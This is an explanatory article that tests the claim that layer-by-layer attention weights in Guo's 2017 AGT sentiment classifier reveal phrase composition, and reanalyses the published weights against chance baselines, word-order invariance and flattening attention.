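# Layer-by-layer attention weights in text classifiers as evidence of phrase structure

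## Attention, layers and phrases: what the claim says

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, such as spam or not spam, sport or business, and favourable or unfavourable film reviews. Most current ones are neural networks. They turn words into lists of numbers, called vectors, and pass the vectors through a series of processing steps, called layers, whose settings are learned from labelled examples. Many of these networks also compute attention weights, which are non-negative numbers assigned to the words in a text. The weights add up to one, and each sets its word's share in a weighted average. Shading every word according to its weight produces a heat map, which appears to show what the network used.

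Some networks have layer-wise attention, a separate set of attention weights at each layer, so one sentence produces a heat map for every layer. Guo (2017), in *A Deep Network with Visual Text Composition Behavior*, interpreted such heat maps as showing that lower layers pick out individual words and higher layers compose phrases and clauses. If that is right, training a network only to label text can produce something like grammatical structure, and the heat maps make it visible. But this interpretation combines several claims that need different evidence.

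### From a review to a class

A classifier with five classes, from very negative to very positive, might be given the film review "Not very good". *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification* (Yang, Yang et al., 2016) describes a standard design for long documents. For a single sentence, this design reduces to four steps.

The classifier first looks up a vector for each word. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, each vector has 200 numbers. The vector for "good" is the same in "a good film" as in any other phrase. In *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks*, Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020) call this lack of context the main disadvantage of such vectors.

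The next part of the network is the encoder, which turns word vectors into vectors that also reflect the surrounding words. Here it consists of two recurrent networks, which move through the sentence in opposite directions and update a running state at every word. Joining the two states at a word gives a new vector of 100 numbers, and the one at "good" now contains some information about "not". Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, point out that a weight computed after an encoder applies to the word in its context. Heavy shading on "good" in a heat map may therefore depend a lot on a neighbouring word that is only lightly shaded.

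The third step computes an attention weight for each word and takes the weighted average of the encoder's vectors, which gives one vector for the whole review. Finally, a learned matrix converts that vector into five scores, one per class, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The classifier outputs the most probable class.

### Two formulas for the weights

The older formula, additive attention, comes from machine translation. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, had their network score every English word afresh for each word of the French output, according to how well it matched the state of the translation so far. A classifier has no translation in progress. The version that Yang and colleagues use, and that Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, later tested, drops that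 state and scores every word with one fixed vector, $c$, which the network learns in training. With $h_i$ for the encoder's vector at word $i$:

$$u_i = \tanh(W h_i + b), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(u_i^\top c)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j^\top c)}, \qquad s = \sum_i \alpha_i h_i$$

The learned matrix $W$ and offset $b$ transform the word's vector, tanh squeezes each resulting number into the range from −1 to 1, and multiplying by $c$ reduces them to a single score. The fraction is the softmax, which raises $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. This gives the attention weight $\alpha_i$, and $s$ is the weighted average that goes on to the next step.

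Suppose the scores for "not", "very" and "good" are 2, 0 and 1. Their exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 2.72, which total 11.11, so the weights are 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. If the score of "not" rises to 5 and the other two scores stay the same, the weight of "not" rises to 0.98 and that of "good" falls to 0.02. Because attention weights are shares of a fixed total, a word may look pale in a heat map only because another word has a high score.

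The formula also does not depend on word order. Each score depends on one vector, and a sum is the same in any order, so information about order must come from the encoder. Serrano and Smith trained some classifiers with no encoder, and these give exactly the same output for "good not very" as for "not very good".

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, around a different formula. In self-attention the words of a sentence are compared with one another. Three learned matrices turn each word's vector into a query, a key and a value. The network multiplies the query of word $i$ with the key of every word $j$ to get the scores, applies softmax, and averages the values accordingly. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, this is

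$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of each query and key. The division keeps the scores moderate. If the components of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their product has variance $d_k$. At the length Vaswani and colleagues chose, 64, that means a typical size of 8 before the division and 1 after it. Very large scores would push softmax into a region where training barely moves it. Self-attention ignores word order just as additive attention does, so a transformer adds a vector encoding each word's position to its word vector.

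A transformer layer runs several of these calculations in parallel, each with its own matrices, and each one is called an attention head. Additive attention gives "Not very good" three weights per layer. A single head gives it nine, one for every ordered pair of words (including each word with itself), and the encoder of the original transformer, with six layers of eight heads, gives it 432. Anyone who wants a heat map with one shade per word has to choose among these weights or combine them. Vaswani and colleagues mention interpretability as a possible side benefit, and they thought, from examples they inspected, that many heads behaved in ways related to sentence structure.

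### Constituents and composition

A constituent is a group of words that forms a unit in a sentence's grammatical tree. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Context-Free Grammars and Constituency Parsing*, give the usual sort of evidence for such units: "three parties from Brooklyn" can stand before the verb "arrive", as other noun phrases can, while "from" on its own cannot. Constituents nest inside one another, and a tree displays the nesting. Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013), in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, happen to use "not very good" as their illustration, with a sentiment label at every node (0 is neutral, ++ very positive):

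```
      not very good (−)
       /           \
   not (0)     very good (++)
                /        \
           very (0)    good (+)
```

"Very good" is a constituent and so is the whole review. "Not very" is a pair of neighbouring words and nothing more.

Whether a string of words is a constituent can also depend on the rest of the sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) gives two examples. In "the boy believed the book fell", the last three words can move to the front ("the book fell, the boy believed"), which is evidence that they form a unit. In "the boy who put the note in the book fell", the same words cannot move to the front. A heat map with those three words shaded would look the same in both cases.

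Composition means building the meaning of a phrase from its parts and the way they are arranged. Arrangement includes how words are grouped as well as their order. For example, "big dogs and cats" has two meanings, depending on whether "big" goes with the dogs or with both animals. In the tree above, "very" and "not" are both neutral by themselves, but "very" strengthens "good" and "not" turns the result negative.

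A much cruder rule can also classify "not very good" as negative. It adds up fixed word scores, say −3 for "not", 0 for "very" and +2 for "good", and gets −1 without grouping the words into phrases. But the same rule fails on "not terrible". If "terrible" scores −3, "not terrible" scores −6, which is worse than "terrible" alone, whereas Socher and colleagues observe that "not terrible" means less bad, though not necessarily good. One correct answer on a negated phrase therefore can't distinguish composition from addition; that requires a pair of phrases on which the two give different results.

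### The Stanford Sentiment Treebank

Socher and colleagues built a large dataset of such phrases, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. A treebank is a collection of sentences with a grammatical tree for each, and this one has 11,855 sentences from film reviews on the Rotten Tomatoes website. A program called the Stanford Parser produced the trees. Three people judged the sentiment of each of the 215,154 distinct phrases in them, using a slider with 25 positions and seeing the phrases in random order. Most of the judgements clustered at a few points, so the researchers merged them into five classes. Short phrases were mostly neutral, and strong sentiment tended to build up in longer ones. The standard split has 8,544 sentences for training, 1,101 for tuning and 2,210 for testing. Because every phrase has its own label, developers can train a classifier on phrases as well as sentences, which already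 gives the network some information about which groups of words belong together.

Accuracy on whole sentences is a poor guide to composition. Socher and colleagues' network, which receives the tree as part of its input and computes each phrase's vector from the vectors of its two parts, put 45.7% of the test sentences in the right one of five classes. A simple statistical classifier that counts neighbouring word pairs was right on 41.9%. The gap was much wider on 21 positive sentences paired with their negations, where the network correctly reversed the sentiment in 15 cases (71.4%) and the word-pair classifier in 4 (19.0%).

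They also negated negative sentences, which a classifier can't handle correctly by just lowering the score of anything containing "not". The tree-based network's positive activation rose by 0.35 on average, while that of the other three models changed by no more than 0.01. The test sets are tiny, but they show a difference between the models that is barely visible in overall accuracy.

### Three claims in one

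The claim that layer-wise attention shows a network building phrases has three parts:

1. Deeper layers select longer stretches of words.
2. Those stretches are constituents.
3. The network's output depends on them as units.

Each part of the claim can be true without the next. Long stretches of attended text can cross phrase boundaries, and a network's attention heat maps could match constituents perfectly while its output depended on something else.

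To test for length, a researcher chooses a threshold, collects every selected run (a stretch of adjacent words whose weights all exceed it), and compares the runs' lengths across layers, using a whole test set rather than a few hand-picked sentences. The result can depend heavily on the threshold, so a trend that appears at only one threshold is weak evidence. With the weights from the softmax example, 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, a threshold of 0.5 selects only "not", 0.2 selects "not" and "good" as separate runs, and 0.05 selects the whole review.

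Testing for constituents requires trees to compare the proposed groups with. The usual score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of proposed groups that are in the tree) and recall (the share of the tree's groups that were proposed). Limisiewicz and Mareček swap the two formulas, which doesn't change F1. The score also needs a baseline, since even groups chosen at random sometimes match. A sentence of $n$ words contains $n(n-1)/2$ stretches of two or more words, and a tree that always branches in two makes $n-1$ of them constituents, a share of $2/n$. That is one in ten for a sentence of twenty words, but two in three for "not very good". A baseline that is harder to beat for English is the right-branching tree, which splits off one word at a time from the left. It matches the tree for "not very good" exactly, without using any knowledge of grammar.

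Dependence is the hardest part to test because it requires an intervention, which means changing something in the network or the text and seeing whether the output changes. One such intervention is erasure, which sets an item's attention weight to zero and rescales the rest. If erasing all of "not very good" changes the predicted class, those words affected the prediction, but not necessarily as a phrase. Under the word-adding rule above, "not" lowers the total by 3 whatever comes after it, so erasing it would also have an effect. Supporting the words "as units" requires evidence that the effect of one word depends on the others, so that "not" lowers the score of "good" and raises the score of "terrible".

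### Convincing or accurate

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. They imagine a system that shades random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with these heat maps than without them, because shaded punctuation would warn them of an error, but the maps would reveal nothing about how the classifier worked.

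They conclude that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality, and that a heat map is a claim about which parts of the input mattered, to be tested like any other claim. Tutek and Šnajder begin with much the same definition of faithful, but they make it concrete by supposing an oracle that marks the words a human reader would judge relevant, which brings human judgement back into the test. Suppose a classifier gets "not very good" right only because "very" was common in the negative reviews it trained on. An accurate heat map of that classifier would shade "very" and so fail their test.

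Grammatical trees raise the same difficulty, since they record how people (or a parser imitating them) divide up a sentence. A close match between heat maps and constituents makes the maps more plausible but does not show that they are faithful. Plausibility may still be some evidence of faithfulness. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports a positive correlation between the two in explanations written by large language models, though the sample was small and GPT-4o judged plausibility. Even a strong correlation of that kind would not establish that a particular heat map is faithful.

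Jacovi and Goldberg also recommend asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input, rather than expecting a yes or no. Any explanation simplifies, so a critic will always find some input on which it is wrong. Under their approach, attention weights could be a fair guide to how one classifier handles film reviews and a bad guide to how another handles questions.

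## A 2017 network whose heat maps seemed to build phrases

Guo, a researcher at the National Research Council Canada, called the network Attention Gated Transformation (AGT). Guo makes the claim most strongly in the abstract of the 2017 paper: successively higher layers compose longer phrases and clauses "until fully composing the sentence".

Guo had image recognition in mind as a comparison. Researchers had already published pictures in which pixels seem to combine into shapes, and shapes into contours, as an image passes through a network. It was still unclear how a network might do the same with words, and the AGT's heat maps seemed to show how.

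### The highway network underneath

The AGT is a modified highway network, a design that Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Training Very Deep Networks*, developed so that networks with many layers could be trained at all. In a plain network, every layer replaces its input with a transformed version. After dozens of replacements the signals that training relies on degrade, and learning stalls. A highway layer can also leave its input alone. For an input vector $x$ and a learned transformation $H$, its output is

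$$y = T \cdot H(x) + (1 - T) \cdot x$$

The transform gate $T$ is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each number in the input $x$. The layer computes them from $x$ with the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which maps any number into that range. If one number in the input is 0.2 and the transformation would turn it into 0.8, the layer passes on 0.2 when the gate is 0, 0.8 when it is 1, and 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35 when it is 0.25.

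A 100-layer highway network trained on a standard set of handwritten digits reached a training error less than a hundredth that of a plain network of similar size.

Srivastava and colleagues also tested whether every layer contributed. In 50-layer networks, they set the gates of one layer at a time to 0, so that the layer merely copied its input. About 60% of the layers in the digit network contributed almost nothing. On a harder set of images with 100 classes, closing the gates of any of the first 40 or so layers noticeably hurt performance. Some layers in this kind of network can therefore contribute almost nothing, and it takes an intervention to find out which ones. Guo reports no such layer-by-layer test for the AGT.

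### What Guo added

Guo gave each of the AGT's 15 layers its own attention weights. Every layer goes back to the original word vectors and averages them afresh. The network has no encoder, so a word's score does not depend on its position or its neighbours. Each layer scores the words by additive attention, with a matrix and a scoring vector of its own, which is why different layers can favour different words. With $x_n$ for the vector of word $n$ and $\alpha_{l,n}$ for its attention weight at layer $l$, the weighted average is

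$$s_l = \sum_n \alpha_{l,n}\, x_n$$

Guo calls $s_l$ the selection vector.

The selection vector then sets the gate. In an ordinary highway network the gate depends on the output of the layer below; here it depends on the words that the current layer has picked out:

$$T_l = \sigma(V_l s_l + b_l)$$

$V_l$ is a learned matrix and $b_l$ a learned offset. Finally, the gate mixes a new transformation with the previous layer's output:

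$$y_1 = s_1, \qquad y_l = T_l \odot f([y_{l-1};\, s_l]) + (1 - T_l) \odot y_{l-1} \quad \text{for } l > 1$$

The semicolon joins two vectors end to end, $\odot$ multiplies them number by number, and $f$ is a learned non-linear transformation. The output of layer 15 goes through two ordinary layers and a softmax, which gives the probabilities of the five sentiment classes.

If layer 1 puts nearly all its weight on "not" in the phrase "not very good", then $y_1$ is roughly the vector for "not". If layer 2 then puts its weight on "good", $f$ receives "not" and "good" together, and because $f$ is non-linear, it can produce something other than the sum of their separate effects. The design therefore allows composition, but it would happen inside $f$, and a heat map shows only the weights $\alpha_{l,n}$.

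### Training and accuracy

Guo trained the AGT on labelled phrases and whole sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, and tested it on sentences only. The word vectors came from GloVe, a public collection with 300 numbers per word, computed from a very large body of unlabelled text. A learned step shared by all words reduced each vector to 200 numbers, the width of every layer. Guo used batches of 50 examples, a learning rate of 0.0005, and dropout, which switches off a random share of a network's units (here 20%) at each training step so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. Guo chose these settings based on results on the validation set.

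The AGT classified 50.5% of the test sentences correctly. Guo compares this with two stronger results, both from networks with an explicit way of combining words.

One is the tree-LSTM, which reached 51.0% in *Improved Semantic Representations From Tree-Structured Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (Tai, Socher and Manning, 2015). An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a recurrent network with gates that help it retain information over long stretches of text. The tree version works up through the sentence's parse tree, as the network of Socher and colleagues does.

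The other is the high-order CNN from *Molding CNNs for text* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2015), which scored 51.2%. A CNN, or convolutional neural network, applies the same small pattern detectors all along a text. This one uses no tree. It multiplies together the transformed vectors of up to three words, which need not be adjacent, and halves the result for every word skipped, so the pair "not … good" in "not nearly as good" counts at a quarter of full strength.

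The gaps between the three networks are too small to rank them. Half a percentage point is 11 of the 2,210 test sentences. Tai and colleagues trained their network five times and got a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and Lei and colleagues found 0.6 for theirs. Guo reports a single score. Newer models score well above all three. In *GTA*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models with 3 and 4 billion parameters, which reached 61.6% and 62.0% on the same test.

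### Removing selection vectors

Guo also reports two ablations, experiments that remove part of a network to see what depends on it. Accuracy fell from 50.5% to 48.5% with only the first layer's selection vector left, and to 49.0% with only the first three left. The remaining twelve selection vectors therefore add about 1.5 points of accuracy, or 33 sentences.

The two-point drop is fairly good evidence that returning to the words at later layers helps. The half-point difference between one vector and three could be chance, given how much such networks vary between training runs. Neither result shows whether the network builds phrases, because removing a selection vector removes whatever words it held, whether or not they were grouped into phrases.

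Three months earlier, Guo, Cherry and Su (2017) had described a closely related network in *End-to-End Multi-View Networks for Text Classification*. It used the same attention formulas to compute eight weighted averages of the word vectors, which they called views. It scored 49.6%, or 51.5% with added convolutional features. In the convolutional version, removing the links between views lowered accuracy to 49.0%, and linking each view only to the one before it, roughly as in the AGT, lowered it to 50.5%.

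| Network | How it combines words | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| High-order CNN (Lei and colleagues) | Patterns of up to three words, gaps allowed | 51.2% |
| Tree-LSTM (Tai and colleagues) | Upwards through a given parse tree | 51.0% |
| AGT (Guo) | 15 selection vectors, one per layer | 50.5% |
| Multi-view network, word vectors only (Guo and colleagues) | 8 linked views | 49.6% |
| AGT, reduced | First 3 selection vectors | 49.0% |
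| AGT, reduced further | First selection vector only | 48.5% |

Letting later selections build on earlier ones does seem to matter, then, which fits Guo's view of the AGT. Yet Guo and colleagues described the multi-view network quite differently. They compared it to a team of readers who each look at a different aspect of a text, and contrasted this with the usual idea of layers refining one another's work. They had some evidence for this. When they trained a simple classifier on each view separately, the first two views were best at recognising neutral sentences and poor at the two negative classes, and each of the other classes had a different best view. If the AGT's layers specialise in the same way, their heat maps would differ from layer to layer without any phrase-building.

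### What counted as a phrase

Guo rescaled the attention weights within each sentence to lie between 0 and 1. In the published examples, the largest value at every layer is 1.00 and the smallest is often above 0, which is consistent with dividing each weight by the largest in the sentence. With that method, the weights 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24 for "not very good" become 1.00, 0.13 and 0.36.

After rescaling, most values across the test set were close to 0 or 1. Guo therefore counted a word as selected if its value exceeded 0.95, and a phrase as "composed and selected" if it consisted of several consecutive selected words. Any selected run counted as a phrase under this definition, regardless of grammar. Guo did not compare these runs with the treebank's trees, although every sentence came with one.

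A rescaled value of 1.00 means that no other word has a higher weight, but the word's share of the total can still vary widely. In the example below, "not" has a value of 1.00 at both layer 1 and layer 8. If Guo did divide by the largest weight, the word's actual share is about 98% at layer 1 and about 10% at layer 8.

### One review from layer 1 to layer 8

Guo's main example is the review "not so much a movie as a picture book for the big screen". These are the rescaled weights that Guo published for five of the layers:

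| Word | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| so | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| much | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| a | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| movie | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| as | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| a | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| picture | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
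| book | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| for | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| the | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| big | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| screen | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Layer 1 selects only "not", one of the three words it selected most often, along with "n't" and "never". According to Guo, layers 2 to 4 then gradually add "book", "screen" and "movie", layers 5 and 6 form "not so much", "picture book" and "big screen", and layers 7 and 8 add "a" and "for".

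The numbers do rise in roughly that order, but under Guo's own rule the phrases appear later or not at all. At layer 6, only "not" and "movie" exceed 0.95. "Not so much" and "big screen" qualify at layer 8, with "much" right at the threshold. "Picture book" never qualifies, because "book" peaks at 0.91. To include "a" and "for", Guo relaxes the rule to words above "the median", which seems to mean 0.5. At that threshold, "picture book" and "big screen" already qualify at layer 4.

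A second review in the paper is better evidence of phrase structure. Four adjacent words in it, "movie never feels formulaic", all have weights above 0.95 from layer 4 to layer 12, and they lack only "the" to be a complete clause. A third review fits less well, because several unselected words separate the two halves of "not only… but also", which Guo lists among the composed phrases.

Guo also speaks loosely of composing the whole sentence. At layer 8, the words above 0.95 in the main example are "not so much movie picture big screen". Read in order, they make a terse kind of sense, but they are scattered through the review.

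Over the whole test set, the longest runs occur in the middle of the network, at layers 8 and 9. Guo's plot, which covers runs of one to four words, shows shorter runs towards both ends of the network. In the main example, layer 15 nearly matches layer 1, with "not" at 1.00 and the next word, "big", at 0.15. The steady lengthening described in the abstract therefore occurs only in the first half of the network.

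### Why Guo took this for composition

Guo's interpretation relies on the wiring as much as on the heat maps. Each layer combines newly selected words with the output of the layers below, so a word that enters early has more chances to combine with others. Guo suggests that this is why informative words such as negations enter first. When "so" and "much" join "not" a few layers later, the network seems to be representing "not so much". Guo explains the return to shorter runs as competition between individual phrases and the whole sentence to dominate the features that reach the classifier, and cites the gate values in support.

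If the AGT did learn to group words into phrases, that would be the obvious explanation for how it came within half a point of the tree-LSTM without receiving a parse tree. The heat maps would also show the layer at which each grouping took place, so a developer whose classifier misread a negated review could find where "not" was combined with the wrong words.

The accuracy has more ordinary explanations, though. The AGT trained on the phrases that Socher and colleagues labelled, which already give some information about how words group. Lei and colleagues' network reached 50.6% with neither trees nor labelled phrases. Pre-trained word vectors matter far more than any of this. Tai and colleagues' tree-LSTM scored 43.9% with randomly initialized word vectors and 51.0% when they were initialized from GloVe, which the AGT also used.

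The pattern also depends on a training setting. Srivastava and colleagues recommend starting the gate offset below zero, at about −1 for a network of 10 layers and −2 for one of 20, so that the layers mostly copy their input at first. Guo started it at +1, which puts a gate at 0.73 before any other input is added, and found that this "encouraged the compositional behavior". Guo does not report what the heat maps looked like with other starting values, or whether accuracy changed too.

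## What that network's equations and published weights show

Guo published the AGT's full equations and, for three test reviews, the rescaled weight of every word at all 15 layers. These are enough to check much of the composition reading without training a model. The calculations below use only those equations and weights, and are not Guo's own.

One of the three is the "picture book" review, with 13 words. The "predictable plot" review, which contains "movie never feels formulaic", has 27, and the "bad company" review, which opens "bad company leaves a bad taste", has 23. These counts include commas, because the AGT weights commas as it does words.

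### Reordering the words changes nothing

Each AGT layer scores word $n$ from its vector $x_n$ alone, as $w_l^\top \tanh(W_l x_n)$, where $W_l$ and $w_l$ are that layer's matrix and scoring vector. Shuffling the words of a review therefore doesn't change any word's score or weight, or any layer's selection vector $s_l$.

The output of layer 1 is $s_1$, which hasn't changed. Every later layer computes its output from the output of the layer below, its own selection vector, and a gate that depends only on that vector. If the layer below gives the same output as before, so does the next one, all the way up to layer 15 and the five class probabilities.

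"Not good, just bad" and "not bad, just good" consist of the same four words and a comma, so the AGT has to give them the same prediction, whatever it learned in training. The picture book review has 13 words, one of which occurs twice, so there are 13!/2, or about 3.1 billion, ways to order it, and all of them get the same output. A reader sees "big screen" as a phrase partly because the two words are next to each other, but the AGT doesn't receive any information about which words are adjacent.

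Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, proposed the same attention formula for data that have no order. In one application, the data are patches cut from a microscope image of tissue, and only the whole image has a diagnosis. They wanted a formula that would give the same result whatever the order of the patches. They note that attention is typically used on items that depend on one another in sequence, and they were unsure at first whether it would be useful without that dependence.

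This limits the claim that the AGT's output depends on phrases as units. The output can depend on "big" and "screen" both being in the review but not on their forming a run, because the runs exist only in the heat map, which shows the weights in the original word order.

### One ranking of the vocabulary per layer

A word's attention weight depends on the rest of the review because softmax normalizes the scores of all the words together, but the word's score is the same in every review. Sun and Lu (2020) distinguish scores from weights in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, and note that when attention reads word vectors directly, the score is a global property of the word. Each AGT layer therefore ranks its entire vocabulary in one fixed order, and a heat map shows where the review's words fall in that ranking, with their scores rescaled for that review.

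*Experiment Segmentation in Scientific Discourse as Clause-level Structured Prediction* (2017) calls this kind of scoring "out of context". It also describes an alternative in which a recurrent network scores each word using the earlier words in its clause. A layer with that scorer could learn to attend to "much" only after "not so", whereas an AGT layer has to give "much" the same score everywhere.

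The published weights fit this exactly. Every repeated word in the three reviews has matching values at all 15 layers. For example, "the" occurs six times in the predictable plot review, before six different words, and its value at layer 8 is 0.10 every time. "Bad" occurs three times in the bad company review, with "company", "taste" and "luck", and its value at layer 1 is 0.95 every time.

Many values also match across reviews. At layer 8, "a" has 0.59 in both the bad company and the picture book reviews, and "the" has 0.10 in all three. Each value is relative to the top word in its own review, so a word's value can differ between reviews. At layer 1, for example, "not" has 1.00 in the picture book review but 0.92 in the bad company review, where "staleness" outscores it. By layer 8 several words in each review share the top value, probably because scores have a ceiling. Since tanh never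 exceeds 1, no score can exceed the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in $w_l$.

These matches undermine what looked like the best example of phrase structure, the four-word run "movie never feels formulaic". "Never", "feels" and "formulaic" all exceed 0.95 by layer 3. "Movie" completes the run at layer 4, when it jumps from 0.15 to 0.98, and breaks it at layer 13, when it drops to 0.62. But "movie" follows nearly the same path in the picture book review, where it stands between "a" and "as" and has no predicate to attach to. Its values there at layers 3, 4 and 13 are 0.16, 0.98 and 0.63, so the jump at layer 4 is weak evidence that the network is attaching a subject to its predicate.

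### Which words rank high

If each layer ranks words one at a time, Sun and Lu's analysis of a simple classifier with two classes and no encoder may help explain the ranking. They worked out how attention scores change during training and found that words strongly associated with one class tend to end up with high scores, while words equally common in both classes do not. But if the number that scales the scores is too large, words for one class can end up with high scores and words for the other with low ones, which makes the weights much harder to interpret.

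Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for a single layer of softmax attention over trained word vectors in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*. They score each word by counting how often it appears in positive texts, subtracting how often it appears in negative ones, and dividing by the total number of words in the data. Before the division, a word found 30 times in positive texts and 10 times in negative ones gets 20, and a word found 20 times in each gets 0. After one training step, each word's vector has moved towards or away from the "positive" direction, roughly in proportion to the word's score.

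The proof for the attention weights themselves needs a stronger assumption. Each text must contain exactly one word that occurs only with its label, and every other word must be perfectly balanced between the labels. Wu and colleagues then train the attention while holding the word vectors fixed. If the attention's direction converges, the predictive word in each text gets the top weight, though in some cases irrelevant words can share it. Real reviews fall far short of these conditions, but a two-layer network that they trained on film and business reviews showed much the same pattern.

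Unlike these models, the AGT has 15 layers, five classes and GloVe word vectors, so neither result applies to it directly. Still, the two results make its first layer look unsurprising. The words with values of at least 0.95 in that layer are "predictable", "never" and "delicate" in one review, "bad" and "staleness" in another, and "not" in the third. All are useful clues to a rating, and a network can find such clues without grouping words.

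### Runs no longer than chance

Guo sees whole sentences composed at layer 8, and several of the runs of words selected there look like phrases, such as "emotional development", "delicate characters" and "bad luck". But when about half the words in a text are selected, some will be neighbours by chance. The runs need to be compared with those in a random selection to see whether they are longer or more numerous.

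Suppose $k$ of a review's $n$ words are selected at random. A run starts wherever a selected word has no selected word directly before it. The chance that the review's first word is selected, and so starts a run, is $k/n$. At each of the other $n-1$ positions, the chance of a selected word preceded by an unselected one is $k(n-k)/(n(n-1))$. Adding these up gives the expected number of runs:

$$\frac{k}{n} + (n-1)\cdot\frac{k(n-k)}{n(n-1)} = \frac{k(n-k+1)}{n}$$

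When the number of selected words is fixed, fewer runs means longer runs. A more general formula in MathWorld's encyclopedia entry *Run* also gives the expected number of runs of at least two words. The table compares both expected counts with the published weights. It includes three words whose weights are printed as exactly 0.95, because Guo lists them as selected.

| Review, at layer 8 | Selected words | Runs | Expected by chance | Runs of two or more words | Expected by chance |
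|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable plot | 13 of 27 | 8 | 7.2 | 3 | 3.3 |
| Bad company | 13 of 23 | 7 | 6.2 | 5 | 3.4 |
| Picture book | 7 of 13 | 4 | 3.8 | 2 | 1.9 |

Every review has slightly more runs of selected words than expected by chance, so the runs are slightly shorter on average. There are 19 in total against an expected 17.2, which is within normal random variation (the standard deviation is about 2). Ten runs have at least two words, against an expected 8.6, and three have at least three words, against an expected 4.1. These counts give no evidence of a tendency to select words in long stretches.

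The longer runs are also doubtful as constituents. Of the three runs of at least three words, only "not so much" could reasonably be called one. "Bad company leaves" contains a subject and its verb but omits the verb's object, "a bad taste". "Movie never feels formulaic" omits the first word of its subject.

Many of the two-word runs match real phrases, but they have a simpler explanation. In the predictable plot review, the unselected words are "the", "is", "of", "on", "because" and the commas. A rule that drops articles, prepositions, commas, "is", "its" and "because" and keeps everything else reproduces Guo's selection for this review exactly. It makes two errors in 63 words, one in each of the other two reviews, where it keeps "timing" and "book". Their values of 0.94 and 0.91 fall just short of the threshold.

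This rule was made up after seeing the answers, so its exact score doesn't mean much. Still, it shows how phrase-like runs can arise. English often puts an adjective directly before its noun, so a filter that removes function words leaves "delicate characters" and "big screen" intact. Removing function words also explains why Guo's condensed reviews are readable, since people write headlines and telegrams the same way.

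Three reviews that an author picked as illustrations can't settle the matter for all 2,210 test sentences. With so few runs, even a moderate tendency towards longer ones could go unnoticed. Guo's plot of run lengths covers the whole test set but doesn't compare them with chance, and runs get longer by chance alone when more words pass the threshold. The formula above implies a chance average of about $n/(n-k+1)$ words per run. For the predictable plot review, that is 1.1 words at layer 1 (3 words selected), 1.8 at layer 8 (13 selected) and 1.2 at layer 15 (5 selected).

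If the number of selected words peaks in the middle layers, random selection would also produce the longest runs there and shorter ones at both ends of the network. A proper test would shuffle the weights within each sentence many times, at every layer, and check whether the real runs are longer than those in the shuffled weights.

### Longer phrases or flatter attention

Many more words pass the threshold at layer 8, apparently because attention is spread more evenly there. Guo describes a selected word as one "receiving more than 95% of the full attention", but 13 words can't each receive 95% of the attention. The published values suggest that Guo divided each weight by the largest in the review. If so, a top word's share of the attention is 1 divided by the sum of the review's rescaled values. In the predictable plot review, the values add up to 6.02 at layer 1, so each top word has 1/6.02,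 or 17%, of the attention. At layer 8 they add up to 17.18, so each top word has only 5.8%, compared with the 3.7% each word would have if all the weights were equal.

| Share of a top word | Layer 1 | Layer 8 | Layer 15 | All weights equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable plot | 17% | 5.8% | 11% | 3.7% |
| Bad company | 15% | 6.0% | 12% | 4.3% |
| Picture book | 98% | 9.7% | 76% | 7.7% |

In these numbers, the process Guo calls composing the sentence is attention becoming flatter. The weights are concentrated at layer 1, spread over most of the content words by layer 8, and partly concentrated again by layer 15. At layer 8, the selection vector is close to a plain average of the content words' vectors.

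The definition fails when the weights are completely flat. If a layer's scoring vector $w_l$ is all zeros, every word gets a score of 0 and the same weight, and every value is 1.00 after rescaling. By Guo's rule, this layer has selected the whole sentence as a single phrase. It would do the same for a random list of words, because its scores don't depend on the words. Since the definition gives its highest rating to a layer that doesn't distinguish between words, it can't be measuring composition, at least not by itself.

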